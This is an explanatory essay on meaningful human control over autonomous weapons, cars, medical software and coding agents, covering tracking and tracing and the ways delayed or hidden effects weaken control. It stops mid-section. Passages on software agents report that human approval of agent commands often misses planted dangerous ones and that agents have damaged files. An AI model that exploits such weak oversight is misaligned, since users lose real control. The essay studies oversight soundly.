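# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems, and how delayed or hidden consequences affect it

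## What is meaningful human control, and why is it demanded?

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that act on their own. It requires enough control that the machine's behavior reflects the human reasons that matter in its situation, and that some person can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 in an argument about weapons. Engineers, philosophers and doctors have since applied it to cars, surgical robots, diagnostic software and programs that run commands on a person's computer. Few people dispute that humans should have some control over such systems, but there is disagreement about how much is enough, which the word "meaningful" does not specify.

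### Autonomy and the loop

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) calls a machine autonomous if it can perform a task without human input once someone has switched it on. The machine doesn't have to be intelligent. Toasters and land mines both qualify, because they run on a simple mechanical switch and nobody steers them afterwards, though their tasks differ. Scharre and Horowitz think it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task, since the same machine may do some things alone and leave others to a person. A self-driving car, for example, finds its own way, but the passenger still picks the destination.

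How much control a person keeps over a machine is separate from how capable the machine is, and is usually described in terms of a loop. When a person is in the loop, the machine waits for approval before it acts. When a person is on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but the person watches it and can step in. When everyone is out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the machine is running.

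Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons in this way, but it counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. It called defences such as C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, automatic, a step short of full autonomy. Its account of C-RAM still shows how limited supervision can be. The operator (the person who instructs, supervises or works beside a system in use) is nominally on the loop, with a veto over C-RAM's choices, but must use it within half a second, and few operators want to contradict the machine.

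### Where the phrase came from

The UK government had assured parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine was hard to reconcile with that assurance. It described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, then said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. In April 2013, Article 36, a British organisation that works against harm from weapons, highlighted the mismatch. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) observed that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. If that is enough to count as human control, every weapon is under human control.

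Article 36 asked for "meaningful" control and listed its requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and "the immediate and longer-term weapon effects". A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack, so a weapon that made several attacks, each needing a new assessment of target and effects, would not meet them, however carefully someone had launched it.

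People soon dropped the words "over individual attacks", as UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in 2014. The shorter phrase, "meaningful human control", could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. These are very different demands. For example, an officer who decides where a system operates and when to turn it off controls the system, but may know nothing about any particular shot.

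By then the phrase had become a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which were still going on in 2026. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) credited Article 36 with the term and warned that without a definition it risked being a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They also objected to demands that soldiers have never met. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly calling off an attack. Soldiers using catapults never had that awareness, and even a thrown rock can't be called back. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot to be in control.

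Their own definition requires people to make informed, conscious decisions about the weapon and to know enough about the target, weapon and context to be sure the act is lawful. These people must also be properly trained, and the weapon must be designed and tested for effective control. The definition keeps Article 36's link between control and information, but it deliberately sets a lower bar, because no government would be persuaded by a definition that outlawed weapons already in uncontroversial use.

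Philosophers then restated the idea without reference to weapons, which allowed it to be applied to other systems. They did this chiefly through two conditions, called tracking (the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of humans) and tracing (its behaviour can be traced back to a person who understands the system and their own moral role). *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists work on automated vehicles, truck platoons, surgical robots, smart homes, diagnosis and content moderation, and works through a further case, software that scores job applicants from video interviews. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) found 42 health-related publications that used the phrase, more than four fifths of them from 2019 or later. Of the 42 publications, 28 gave it only a paragraph or two, and many never explained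 what it meant.

The newest application is to software agents, which are programs built on language models that plan a task and carry out many of its steps, such as editing files, with little direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the role of the human in the loop in these systems to several older traditions. In aviation, the person's role is to prevent unintended harm. In the weapons debate, it is to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning, it is to provide responses that are used as training material. The user of an agent has all these roles at once, usually while trying to get something else done.

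### Who answers for the machine?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias uses a candle to show how closely everyday practice ties blame to control. If a candle burns a house down in the ordinary way, people hold whoever lit it responsible, but if it explodes, they blame the manufacturer. Users learn what a device will do from its manual or, for a candle, from common knowledge, and with that knowledge they take over control from the maker. On this account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them.

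Matthias argues that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over some of their actions to answer for them. He imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, estimates how hard each stretch was to cross, and chooses its route by comparing new ground with old. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to do so. The programmer can say that the method was appropriate and correctly written, and that the rover chose its route using data it gathered after landing. The same reasoning applies to a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, and that no traditional notion of responsibility would close the gap.

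Blaming whoever chose to sell or install a machine still leaves nobody responsible for the particular harm it causes. Matthias accepts that a lift maker who keeps quiet about the risks may well be responsible for selling the lift, but that responsibility covers only the sale. Human Rights Watch examined who could be held liable for an unlawful killing by a robot, and found it difficult, and arguably unfair, to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable. Punishing the robot is not an option either.

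Advocates of meaningful human control want designers and users to ensure beforehand that somebody has the knowledge and power that fair blame requires, rather than look for a culprit afterwards. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) raises the objection that restricting a system built to act alone defeats the purpose of autonomy. Military commanders delegate to subordinate commanders and leave them room to act, and "command" would describe that relationship better than "control". This is a reasonable complaint about the word, but the comparison overlooks Matthias's worry, since a rover cannot answer for a bad decision as a subordinate officer can.

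### Should a machine decide at all?

Another reason for demanding human control would remain even if the legal problem of blame were solved. Heyns, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, told the UN in 2013 that lethal robots might be unacceptable partly because no machine should decide whether a person lives or dies. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) repeated the report's statement that machines lack "morality and mortality", and its view that if delegating that decision is wrong in itself, it can't be justified however competent the machine is.

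Article 36 made a legal argument for human control. The laws of war forbid an attack when the civilian harm a commander expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula determines what counts as excessive, so someone has to judge. In Article 36's view, the law also draws its force from people who were free to break it and chose to comply.

Horowitz and Scharre respond by asking what problem remains if an autonomous weapon can meet every requirement of the laws of war. Defenders of such weapons also argue that a robot will not kill out of fear or anger. Human Rights Watch replies that it will not hold back out of compassion either. Measurement can help answer whether machines or soldiers kill more civilians, but not whether a machine should make the choice to kill, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that.

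Outside war, the objection that a machine should not make such choices has little force for lifts and much more for hospitals. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) examined it in a simulated pandemic, in which a health professional and a software agent had to allocate too few places among patients. If a company accepted full liability for everything such an agent did, patients would know whom to sue, but people who think a machine should not choose between patients would still object.

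### Approval without control

Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. This person has no meaningful control over the weapon because they know nothing about the target or the consequences. Article 36 (2015) likewise insisted that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

Many software agents ask a person's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of one such coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. So the company also paid 1,053 testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous one. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a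 session, but about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. The decline over a session is harder to explain that way, because they had no more at stake at the start.

Closer attention from users would not always have helped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent do everything without asking, to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 (some reports are in both groups), the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not how it would affect the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

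A reviewer also needs the authority to reject a proposal. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes a UK parliamentary committee's finding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement, and adds that the reviewer must have real permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement in the time available. Even with ample time and authority, a review can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that where approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy gives it. Anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard should be able to show how often reviewers reject proposals and whether they notice a wrong one planted as a test.

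### Feeling in control, and effects out of sight

People can be badly mistaken about how much control they have. Felt control is how much control a person reports having, while actual control is how far their choices and values shape the outcome. Someone who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing and sees the lights change will feel in control of them, even if the lights run on a timer and the button does nothing. Actual control can also exist without the feeling. A person who set a thermostat in October still controls the temperature in January, even if they haven't thought about it since.

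Designers have reason to care about both actual control and the feeling of control, but are tempted to settle for the feeling. In interviews with physicians about software that recommends treatments, *Many roads lead to Rome* found that almost all wanted to keep final responsibility, and that their perception of being in charge mattered more for this than their actual control. They also wanted to be able to overrule the software at any time, which requires actual control. Researchers assessing meaningful human control therefore have to observe behaviour as well as ask people about their experience. Van der Waa and colleagues separate experienced control from whether the team's behaviour fits ethical guidelines and the person's own values, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) pairs questionnaires with measures of what drivers did in a simulator.

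The gap between how much control operators feel they have and how much they actually have can grow when they don't see the consequences of their decisions. A delayed effect is one that the operator learns of only after making further decisions. For example, if a shower has a long pipe, a bather who finds the water cold may turn the tap again before the first turn has taken effect, and the combined turns eventually make the water scalding. A hidden effect never reaches the operator through the ordinary working of the system. If an email filter deletes a job offer, the sender assumes the recipient isn't interested, and the recipient goes on thinking that the filter works well. Waiting longer between turns can help the bather, but waiting won't reveal the deleted email, so someone has to check what the filter has removed.

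Larger systems have the same problem. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that people may notice the undesirable impacts of lightly supervised AI only in hindsight. In their hiring example, an employer can see how the people it hired turn out, but not how a good applicant rejected by the software does in a job elsewhere.

Before introducing a rover that learns, Matthias describes a simpler case. A technician on Earth steers a rover by remote control. The radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody would hold the technician responsible. Although a person is steering the whole time and the rover decides nothing for itself, the delay and poor visibility are enough to take away the control on which responsibility depends.

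Delayed or hidden consequences pose a problem for meaningful human control because the standard depends on information. Article 36 wanted operators to know the longer-term effects of an attack before they launched it, and Horowitz and Scharre wanted informed decisions. It is unclear whether someone can control effects they cannot yet see or will never see.

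## What must be true for a person to be in control?

Whether people control effects they never see depends on what control requires. The most detailed account comes from philosophers who asked how much control people need over their own actions before others can fairly blame them. Researchers on autonomous systems later adapted that account.

### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

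A process responds to reasons if it would lead the person to recognise good reasons in many situations and to act on them in at least some. Someone with agoraphobia may see from a window that a stranger needs help, agree that they ought to go out, and still stay indoors. Their own mind keeps them there, but even a strong reason to leave makes no difference, so they lack guidance control. The theory concerns only how the process that actually operated tends to behave, so the person need not have been able to make things turn out differently.

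People make a decision-making process their own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin afterwards, because they knew it was random when they chose to rely on it. But when someone acts on ideas that a cult drilled into them, the process isn't theirs, even if it responds perfectly well to reasons.

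In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extended the theory to machines. They chose it partly because it doesn't tie responsibility to a power that only humans have. Some philosophers think people are responsible only if their choices don't result from ordinary causes, and on that view a person who hands a decision to a machine may automatically lose responsibility for it. Fischer and Ravizza think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, so adding a machine to the causes need not end anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat a car or a weapon as part of the process through which its users and makers act. They turn the requirement that the process respond to reasons into the tracking condition, and the requirement that it be the person's own into the tracing condition.

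### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final against Nadal, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. In fact rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Play resumes later, and Federer does win. The viewer's belief was true and reasonable, but few people would call it knowledge. Nozick explains why by saying that a person S knows a proposition P only if:

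1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The viewer would have believed in Federer's victory even if Nadal had come back to win, so condition 3 fails.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to machines. One program learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies and sorted new photos correctly, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record on past cases is weak evidence of tracking, because tracking also covers situations that haven't come up yet. Probabilistic software can still pass the test, but someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

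A system under meaningful human control must track both the facts and the human reasons that bear on them. If a commander would hold fire because children are present, the weapon has to detect the children and hold fire. It would fail if it detected them and fired anyway, or if it was programmed to hold fire but couldn't tell a child from a soldier. The number of software layers between the person and the effect doesn't matter. The reasons must be human, but they can come from designers or lawmakers as well as the operator, so a car that overrides its driver's command to speed may still be under human control.

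Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to the path the archer chose. Devitt says that a human doesn't control this arrow, even though it follows human intent. Under the tracking condition, however, following the relevant human reasons is a large part of control. Devitt also considers a projectile that could abort its mission if a child walked into the target building. By the tracking condition, whoever fired it would have gained some control, although many people would say they had given some up.

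### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to respond to reasons at the time. People still blame the driver because they trace the crash to an earlier, sober decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, people would trace the crash to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to systems that involve many people. Airliners carry equipment that steers them away from collisions, and pilots normally defer to it in an emergency, though they can override it. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the equipment will let the pilot do what they ought to do. If the pilot neglects this and then can't avoid a crash, the pilot is responsible because of the missed check. If the pilot checked properly but an engineer did not, the engineer is responsible. Designers are obliged not to make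 such checks unreasonably hard.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for it. Understanding what the system can do includes knowing its possible effects, which is harder if they come late or stay hidden. The same person must meet both requirements. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, someone who does meet it has both the means and the motive to prevent harm.

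### A car with a half-attentive driver

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. Its driver may let go of the wheel but must stay alert and be ready to take over. The car doesn't monitor the driver, but it shows a message and sounds an alarm if it needs help. The manufacturer's advertising emphasizes how much the car can do by itself.

Suppose the driver is listening to a podcast and glancing at the road now and then when a white truck crosses ahead. The car's software classifies the truck as sky, as happened in a fatal crash in 2016. No alarm sounds, because the software hasn't detected a problem. The car has failed to track a fact that matters to everyone involved. But the tracking condition applies to the car and driver together, so it may still hold if the driver would notice the truck and brake in time. It is uncertain whether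 a half-attentive driver would, and on most trips nobody finds out. A year without an accident doesn't show that the driver would, just as a run of correct labels didn't show that the program could recognise wolves.

Tracing may also fail. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes manufacturers who know the limits of their cars and of human attention, but shift responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions. The drivers know they are responsible, but badly overestimate the car or their own ability to take over. Signing the terms doesn't fix this, because it doesn't improve the drivers' understanding. But if a driver understood the limits and chose to stop watching the road anyway, their responsibility traces back to that choice, as a drunk driver's does to the decision to drink.

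The two failures need different remedies. Better sensors would improve tracking, and so would a separate lane for automated cars, which would keep them out of situations their software can't handle. Improving tracing requires training and licensing, and research into whether ordinary drivers can do what the manufacturer expects of them.

Tracking and tracing also need different evidence. In simulator experiments, Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, found that records of behaviour could capture some aspects of tracking during particular encounters, but that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone. For example, two drivers may brake at the same moment although only one understands the car. Suryana also argues that drivers keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially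 hazardous. If that is right, a smooth and comfortable ride weakens the awareness that tracing relies on.

### Near and distant reasons

Drivers have many reasons at once, and a car can't act on all of them. Traffic psychologists often use John Michon's division of driving into planning a route, choosing manoeuvres and operating the controls. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this division makes control too easy to achieve. Under it, a person might count as controlling a car just because it took them where they wanted to go, even if they barely understood how it did so. It also lets software count as a controller in the same sense as a person, although only the person can be held responsible.

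Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ordering reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. When a car steers right, the nearest reason may be the driver's intention to steer right. Behind that is an intention to leave the motorway, then a plan to go home and get to bed early, and then a general goal of doing well at work. Near reasons, such as an intention to brake, tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action than distant ones, such as the value of safety. Distant reasons may also belong to people who aren't in the car. Traffic lights and road rules express the intentions of planners and lawmakers, so a car that obeys them responds to those people as well as to its driver.

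*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) examines a rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest for settling conflicts between reasons. Under this rule, an automated car should act on the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive manually and the car lets her. A few minutes later, she fails to slow down for an obstruction. Her wish to drive now conflicts with the more distant reason of safety, so the car takes over.

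The rule works well for Lucy because nearly everyone agrees that safety should prevail. It would give strange results if it applied to every reason on the scale. If a driver who had planned an early night decided on the way home to visit a friend, the distant plan would override the new intention and the car would not leave the route home. Somebody has to choose which distant reasons may overrule the driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this, and say that reasonable people may disagree about the choice. Designers can use the scale to list the relevant reasons, but not to decide which ones deserve priority.

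### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are hard to apply directly, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translated them into four properties that a design team can work on.

One requirement is an explicit moral operational design domain. Car makers already specify the conditions, such as road types and weather, in which their automation should work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what the system ought and ought not to do. A hammer can be used to injure someone, for example, but ought not to be. For the car, the relevant values might include safety, short journeys and independence for older people. These values can conflict, and because people disagree about them, the boundaries of the domain will stay blurred. Humans therefore have to decide when the system may operate outside the domain.

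Another property is that the people and the software have compatible representations of the situation and of each other's abilities. A car is in danger if its software has handed control to the driver but the driver thinks the car is still steering. In hiring, an employer, an applicant and a scoring program may each use a different definition of "teamwork".

The people involved also need enough ability and authority to act on their responsibilities. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

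responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The half-attentive driver's situation breaks this rule. They have the authority to take the wheel at any time, but they have lost situation awareness, meaning they no longer perceive and understand events well enough to predict what comes next. Because their ability is now less than their authority, it is unfair to hold them fully responsible. A manager who has the final say over hiring but just approves the software's list is in a similar position.

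The remaining property is an explicit link between what the system does and the decisions of people who know they are responsible. People who make a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they will answer for it. Someone must also record these decisions so that investigators can later find the ones that led to a particular action by the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may demand more than the original tracing condition. The addition is sensible because an engineer who understood everything but left no record would satisfy the original condition, but no one could verify it.

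### Informed choices in sufficient time

Boardman and Butcher (2019) define meaningful human control as the ability to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence the system, so as to bring about an effect the person wants or prevent one they don't. This definition doesn't mention moral reasons, and it is easier to test because an experimenter can check what someone knew, how long they had, and whether their choice changed anything. By this definition, a driver whose car warns them half a second before a collision lacks control because they have too little time to act. Someone who fires a weapon whenever a light comes on also lacks control, because they don't know enough to make an informed choice.

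The definition can lead to different conclusions from tracking and tracing. Suppose a driver could take over in good time but thinks only the manufacturer will have to answer for a crash, while the manufacturer thinks only the driver will. The driver can make informed and timely choices, but nobody satisfies the tracing condition. The opposite happens with a driverless taxi that tracks the rules of the road and whose designers understand and accept responsibility for it. The passenger can't influence the driving, but the taxi may still be under meaningful human control through its designers.

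The taxi satisfies Boardman and Butcher's requirements too, but only if choices made long before the trip count. Wood (2026) argues that they should. Wood defends weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch, if the people who deploy them know the weapons' limits and set suitable constraints. One example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A commander can restrict it to areas without farms or building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out, and can set it to switch off after an hour. Wood considers this meaningful control and points out that armies already rely on such precautions when they fire long-range artillery.

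Wood also thinks the tracking condition demands too much. A thermostat does what its owner wants but can't respond to moral reasons. Suppose a colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is coming to visit, and the owner forgets to change the setting, so the thermostat cools the room. Wood says the owner still controls the thermostat but has failed in an obligation. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but is grossly negligent in using it.

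Part of this dispute is about what "the system" includes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people around a device as part of the system, and don't expect the device to weigh moral reasons by itself. They agree with Wood that control needn't be close in space or time. But they would add that a commander must be able to judge all the relevant limits beforehand, and they doubt that current procedures ensure this. Wood's argument also depends on excluding machines that keep learning after deployment, so it doesn't apply to the machines for which Matthias first described a responsibility gap.

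### Whose reasons count?

*The many meanings of meaningful human control* shows that each of the phrase's three words raises many questions. For example, the tracking condition says that a system must respond to relevant "human" reasons, but it doesn't specify which humans' reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open which people and which reasons count. They say the answer depends on the setting and is a moral question that a definition shouldn't settle. A car should follow society's traffic rules rather than one driver's peculiar reading of them, and a care robot should respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot should. As a result, two people can accept the definition, agree on every fact about a system, and still disagree about whether it is under control. A regulator who wants to apply the tracking condition must therefore first specify which people and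 reasons count.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway in an unlawful attack. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. This makes it easy to blame the commander. But it also creates a related ambiguity in their condition about relevant moral reasons, since the weapon seems to satisfy that condition even though the commander ignored the most important of those reasons.

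Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes two kinds of reasons that this case conflates. Motivating reasons are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act. Normative reasons are facts that count in favour of an action, whether or not anyone notices them. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, like several others, had described tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

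Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake and returns to guidance control to explain why. People with an irresistible addiction respond to their motivating reasons, since they want the drug and act on that desire. But they lack control because they can't respond to their normative reasons, the good reasons they have to stop. If tracking gets its plausibility from guidance control, it too must concern normative reasons.

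Kozlovski objects that a car built this way might become a moral supervisor. For example, a gambling addict might tell the car to drive to a casino, planning to gamble away their child's college fund. There are excellent reasons not to go, but it isn't clear that the car should refuse. Designers could avoid the problem by placing the choice of destination outside the car's moral operational design domain. That seems the right solution in practice, though it means someone other than the car or the driver decides in advance which good reasons the car will ignore.

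Good reasons also don't always favour one option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal. Kozlovski thinks such cases are common and make it impossible to give every reason a numerical weight. An officer deciding how to deal with a mutiny has to balance justice against expediency, and more data or computing power won't reveal a single best answer. If software recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another in a case like this, a doctor can't justify the choice just by citing the patient's age, because other factors favoured the other patient. The doctor needs to know what trade-off the designers built in. Kozlovski mentions two possible approaches, adopting a more precise standard or letting a person commit to one option, but nobody has yet worked out how either would fit with meaningful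 human control.

### Is tracing enough?

Veluwenkamp's distinction also raises a problem about responsibility. Advocates of meaningful human control want to use it to identify who is responsible when a system causes harm, and many think tracking helps. If a car responds to the driver's reasons, they argue, the driver is in control and so is responsible. But some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, hold that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. If an action would produce the most happiness, the driver and the designer both have reason to want it. On these theories, no normative reasons belong to the driver in particular, so tracking can't identify the driver as the one responsible.

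Advocates could reject those moral theories, but many people hold them. Advocates could instead return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but would then lose the support of guidance control. Veluwenkamp prefers to separate the two conditions, so that tracking requires the system to respond to good reasons, whoever has them, and tracing alone determines who is responsible.

The case of the unlawful attack supports this proposal. The commander is to blame because they knew what the weapon would do and used it anyway. The fact that the weapon tracked their reasons adds little to this explanation. But tracing requires only one suitable person. If a designer, a fleet manager and a driver all understand a car and accept responsibility for it, tracing provides no way to divide the blame between them. The rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed authority would help, because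 people with less power to change the outcome would bear less responsibility.

### Are there gaps to close?

Some philosophers think meaningful human control is meant to solve a problem, the responsibility gap, that is rare or doesn't exist. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, outlines the dispute. Sceptics argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness already cover the vast majority of cases. On their view, someone who installs an unpredictable machine without proper precautions can be blamed for negligence. Those who believe in the gap reply, as Matthias does, that even careful people can't foresee everything a learning system will do.

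Kozlovski discusses a case that tests both positions. Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects April's job application on the advice of software that is biased against Black women. The software is accredited and gives no reasons, and Herbert justifiably believes that it is fair. It seems wrong to blame Herbert. He can explain the rejection only by saying that the software recommended it, and the rejection doesn't express any prejudice of his. A sceptic would ask whether the people who built or accredited the software were careless. Often they will have been. If everyone took reasonable care, the sceptic has to call the discrimination an accident, which April may find hard to accept.

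Meaningful human control matters whether or not responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp distinguishes the worry that nobody is responsible from the worry that nobody can tell who is. Even if someone is always responsible, investigators may be unable to identify that person among the many who worked on a system. Whoever will be held responsible should also have enough control to deserve it.

Ordinary people don't always assign blame the way the philosophers recommend. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments in which 780 people were told about a hospital triage system that misclassified a patient, who died as a result. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. In the first experiment, their ratings of the nurse were very similar whether the nurse was in the loop or only on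 it, and differed greatly only when the nurse was out of the loop.

The second experiment also varied whether the system satisfied tracking and tracing. When it didn't, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more. This effect was statistically clear but modest, accounting for roughly 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings. Ratings of the nurse did not change significantly. People reading about one fictional death may judge differently from a court or a grieving family, and their intuitions don't decide what is fair. But the result suggests that if a hospital puts a nurse in the loop who understands too little to control the system, the public may blame that nurse as much as one who understands enough.

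## How can delayed or hidden effects weaken control?

People mostly learn what a machine will do by using it and watching the results, which is also how they discover that they have given it a bad instruction. If the results arrive late, they keep giving the bad instruction until then, and if the results never arrive, they may never stop. SIPRI (2020), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, describes a similar concern that autonomy in weapons puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences.

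Distance in time doesn't always weaken control, since it can also give people a chance to think. Much depends on where the delay falls.

### Three lags

Suppose a hospital uses software to decide whether to admit emergency patients or send them home. On Monday, the manager sets a rule for the software. On Wednesday, the software applies the rule and sends a man home. On Friday, his infection spreads. His family takes him to a different hospital, and the manager doesn't hear about it until the following Tuesday.

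These eight days contain three lags. The action lag runs from the instruction to the act (Monday to Wednesday), and during it the manager could still change the rule. The effect lag runs from the act to its effect (Wednesday to Friday), and during it a nurse could still phone the man and tell him to come back. The reporting lag runs from the effect until the person in charge learns of it (Friday to Tuesday), and it never ends if the effect is hidden. By the time this lag begins, the harm has happened, and the software is still applying the rule to other patients.

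An action lag can be useful. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defence. Five seconds is ten times as long as a C-RAM operator gets, although C-RAM would presumably be exempt because it shoots down incoming shells. An operator with five seconds has time to stop an attack that looks wrong, but not to find out much that isn't already on the screen.

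A longer action lag gives people more time to think, but their instruction may be out of date when the machine acts on it. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise when it does. For example, before a surveillance drone takes off, a soldier might forbid it to fly low over civilians, or the soldier might watch its video during the flight and take over when civilians appear. The soldier has time to deliberate before the flight but must guess circumstances that will be visible only later, when there may be only moments to act. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

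During the effect lag, events may unfold in ways that nobody intended. Devitt compares an expert archer, who senses the wind changing and shoots during a lull, with a novice who shoots without considering the wind. Neither can correct the arrow in flight, but the expert has more control because they allowed for what might happen on the way. The longer the flight, the more the archer has to allow for. Devitt notes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people accepted that circumstances could change before a shot landed, and regarded the resulting civilian deaths as terrible but not immoral.

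### Steering by results

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen, and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Engineers call this feedback control. It copes with disturbances that nobody predicted, such as an open window, and can make a good system out of poor components. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) also lists two drawbacks of feedback, which are that it passes measurement errors on to the system and can make the system unstable.

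Delay is a common cause of instability, as in the shower with the long pipe. Suppose the water is 8 degrees too cold, and the bather always adjusts the tap by the full difference they feel. Without a delay, one turn is enough. But with the long pipe, the bather always feels the result of the previous setting. The first turn puts the tap right, but the water still feels cold, so the bather turns it up by another 8 degrees. If they continue, the tap will swing between 8 degrees too hot and 8 degrees too cold forever. If they correct only half the difference each time, they will overshoot by just 2 degrees and the water will settle. The delay forces them to correct more cautiously, so the water takes longer to become comfortable.

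How much delay is tolerable depends on how quickly errors grow. Åström illustrates this with an upright stick that someone is trying to balance. Short sticks fall faster than long ones. The shortest stick that a person or machine can reliably balance has a length in metres of roughly

100 × (delay in seconds)²

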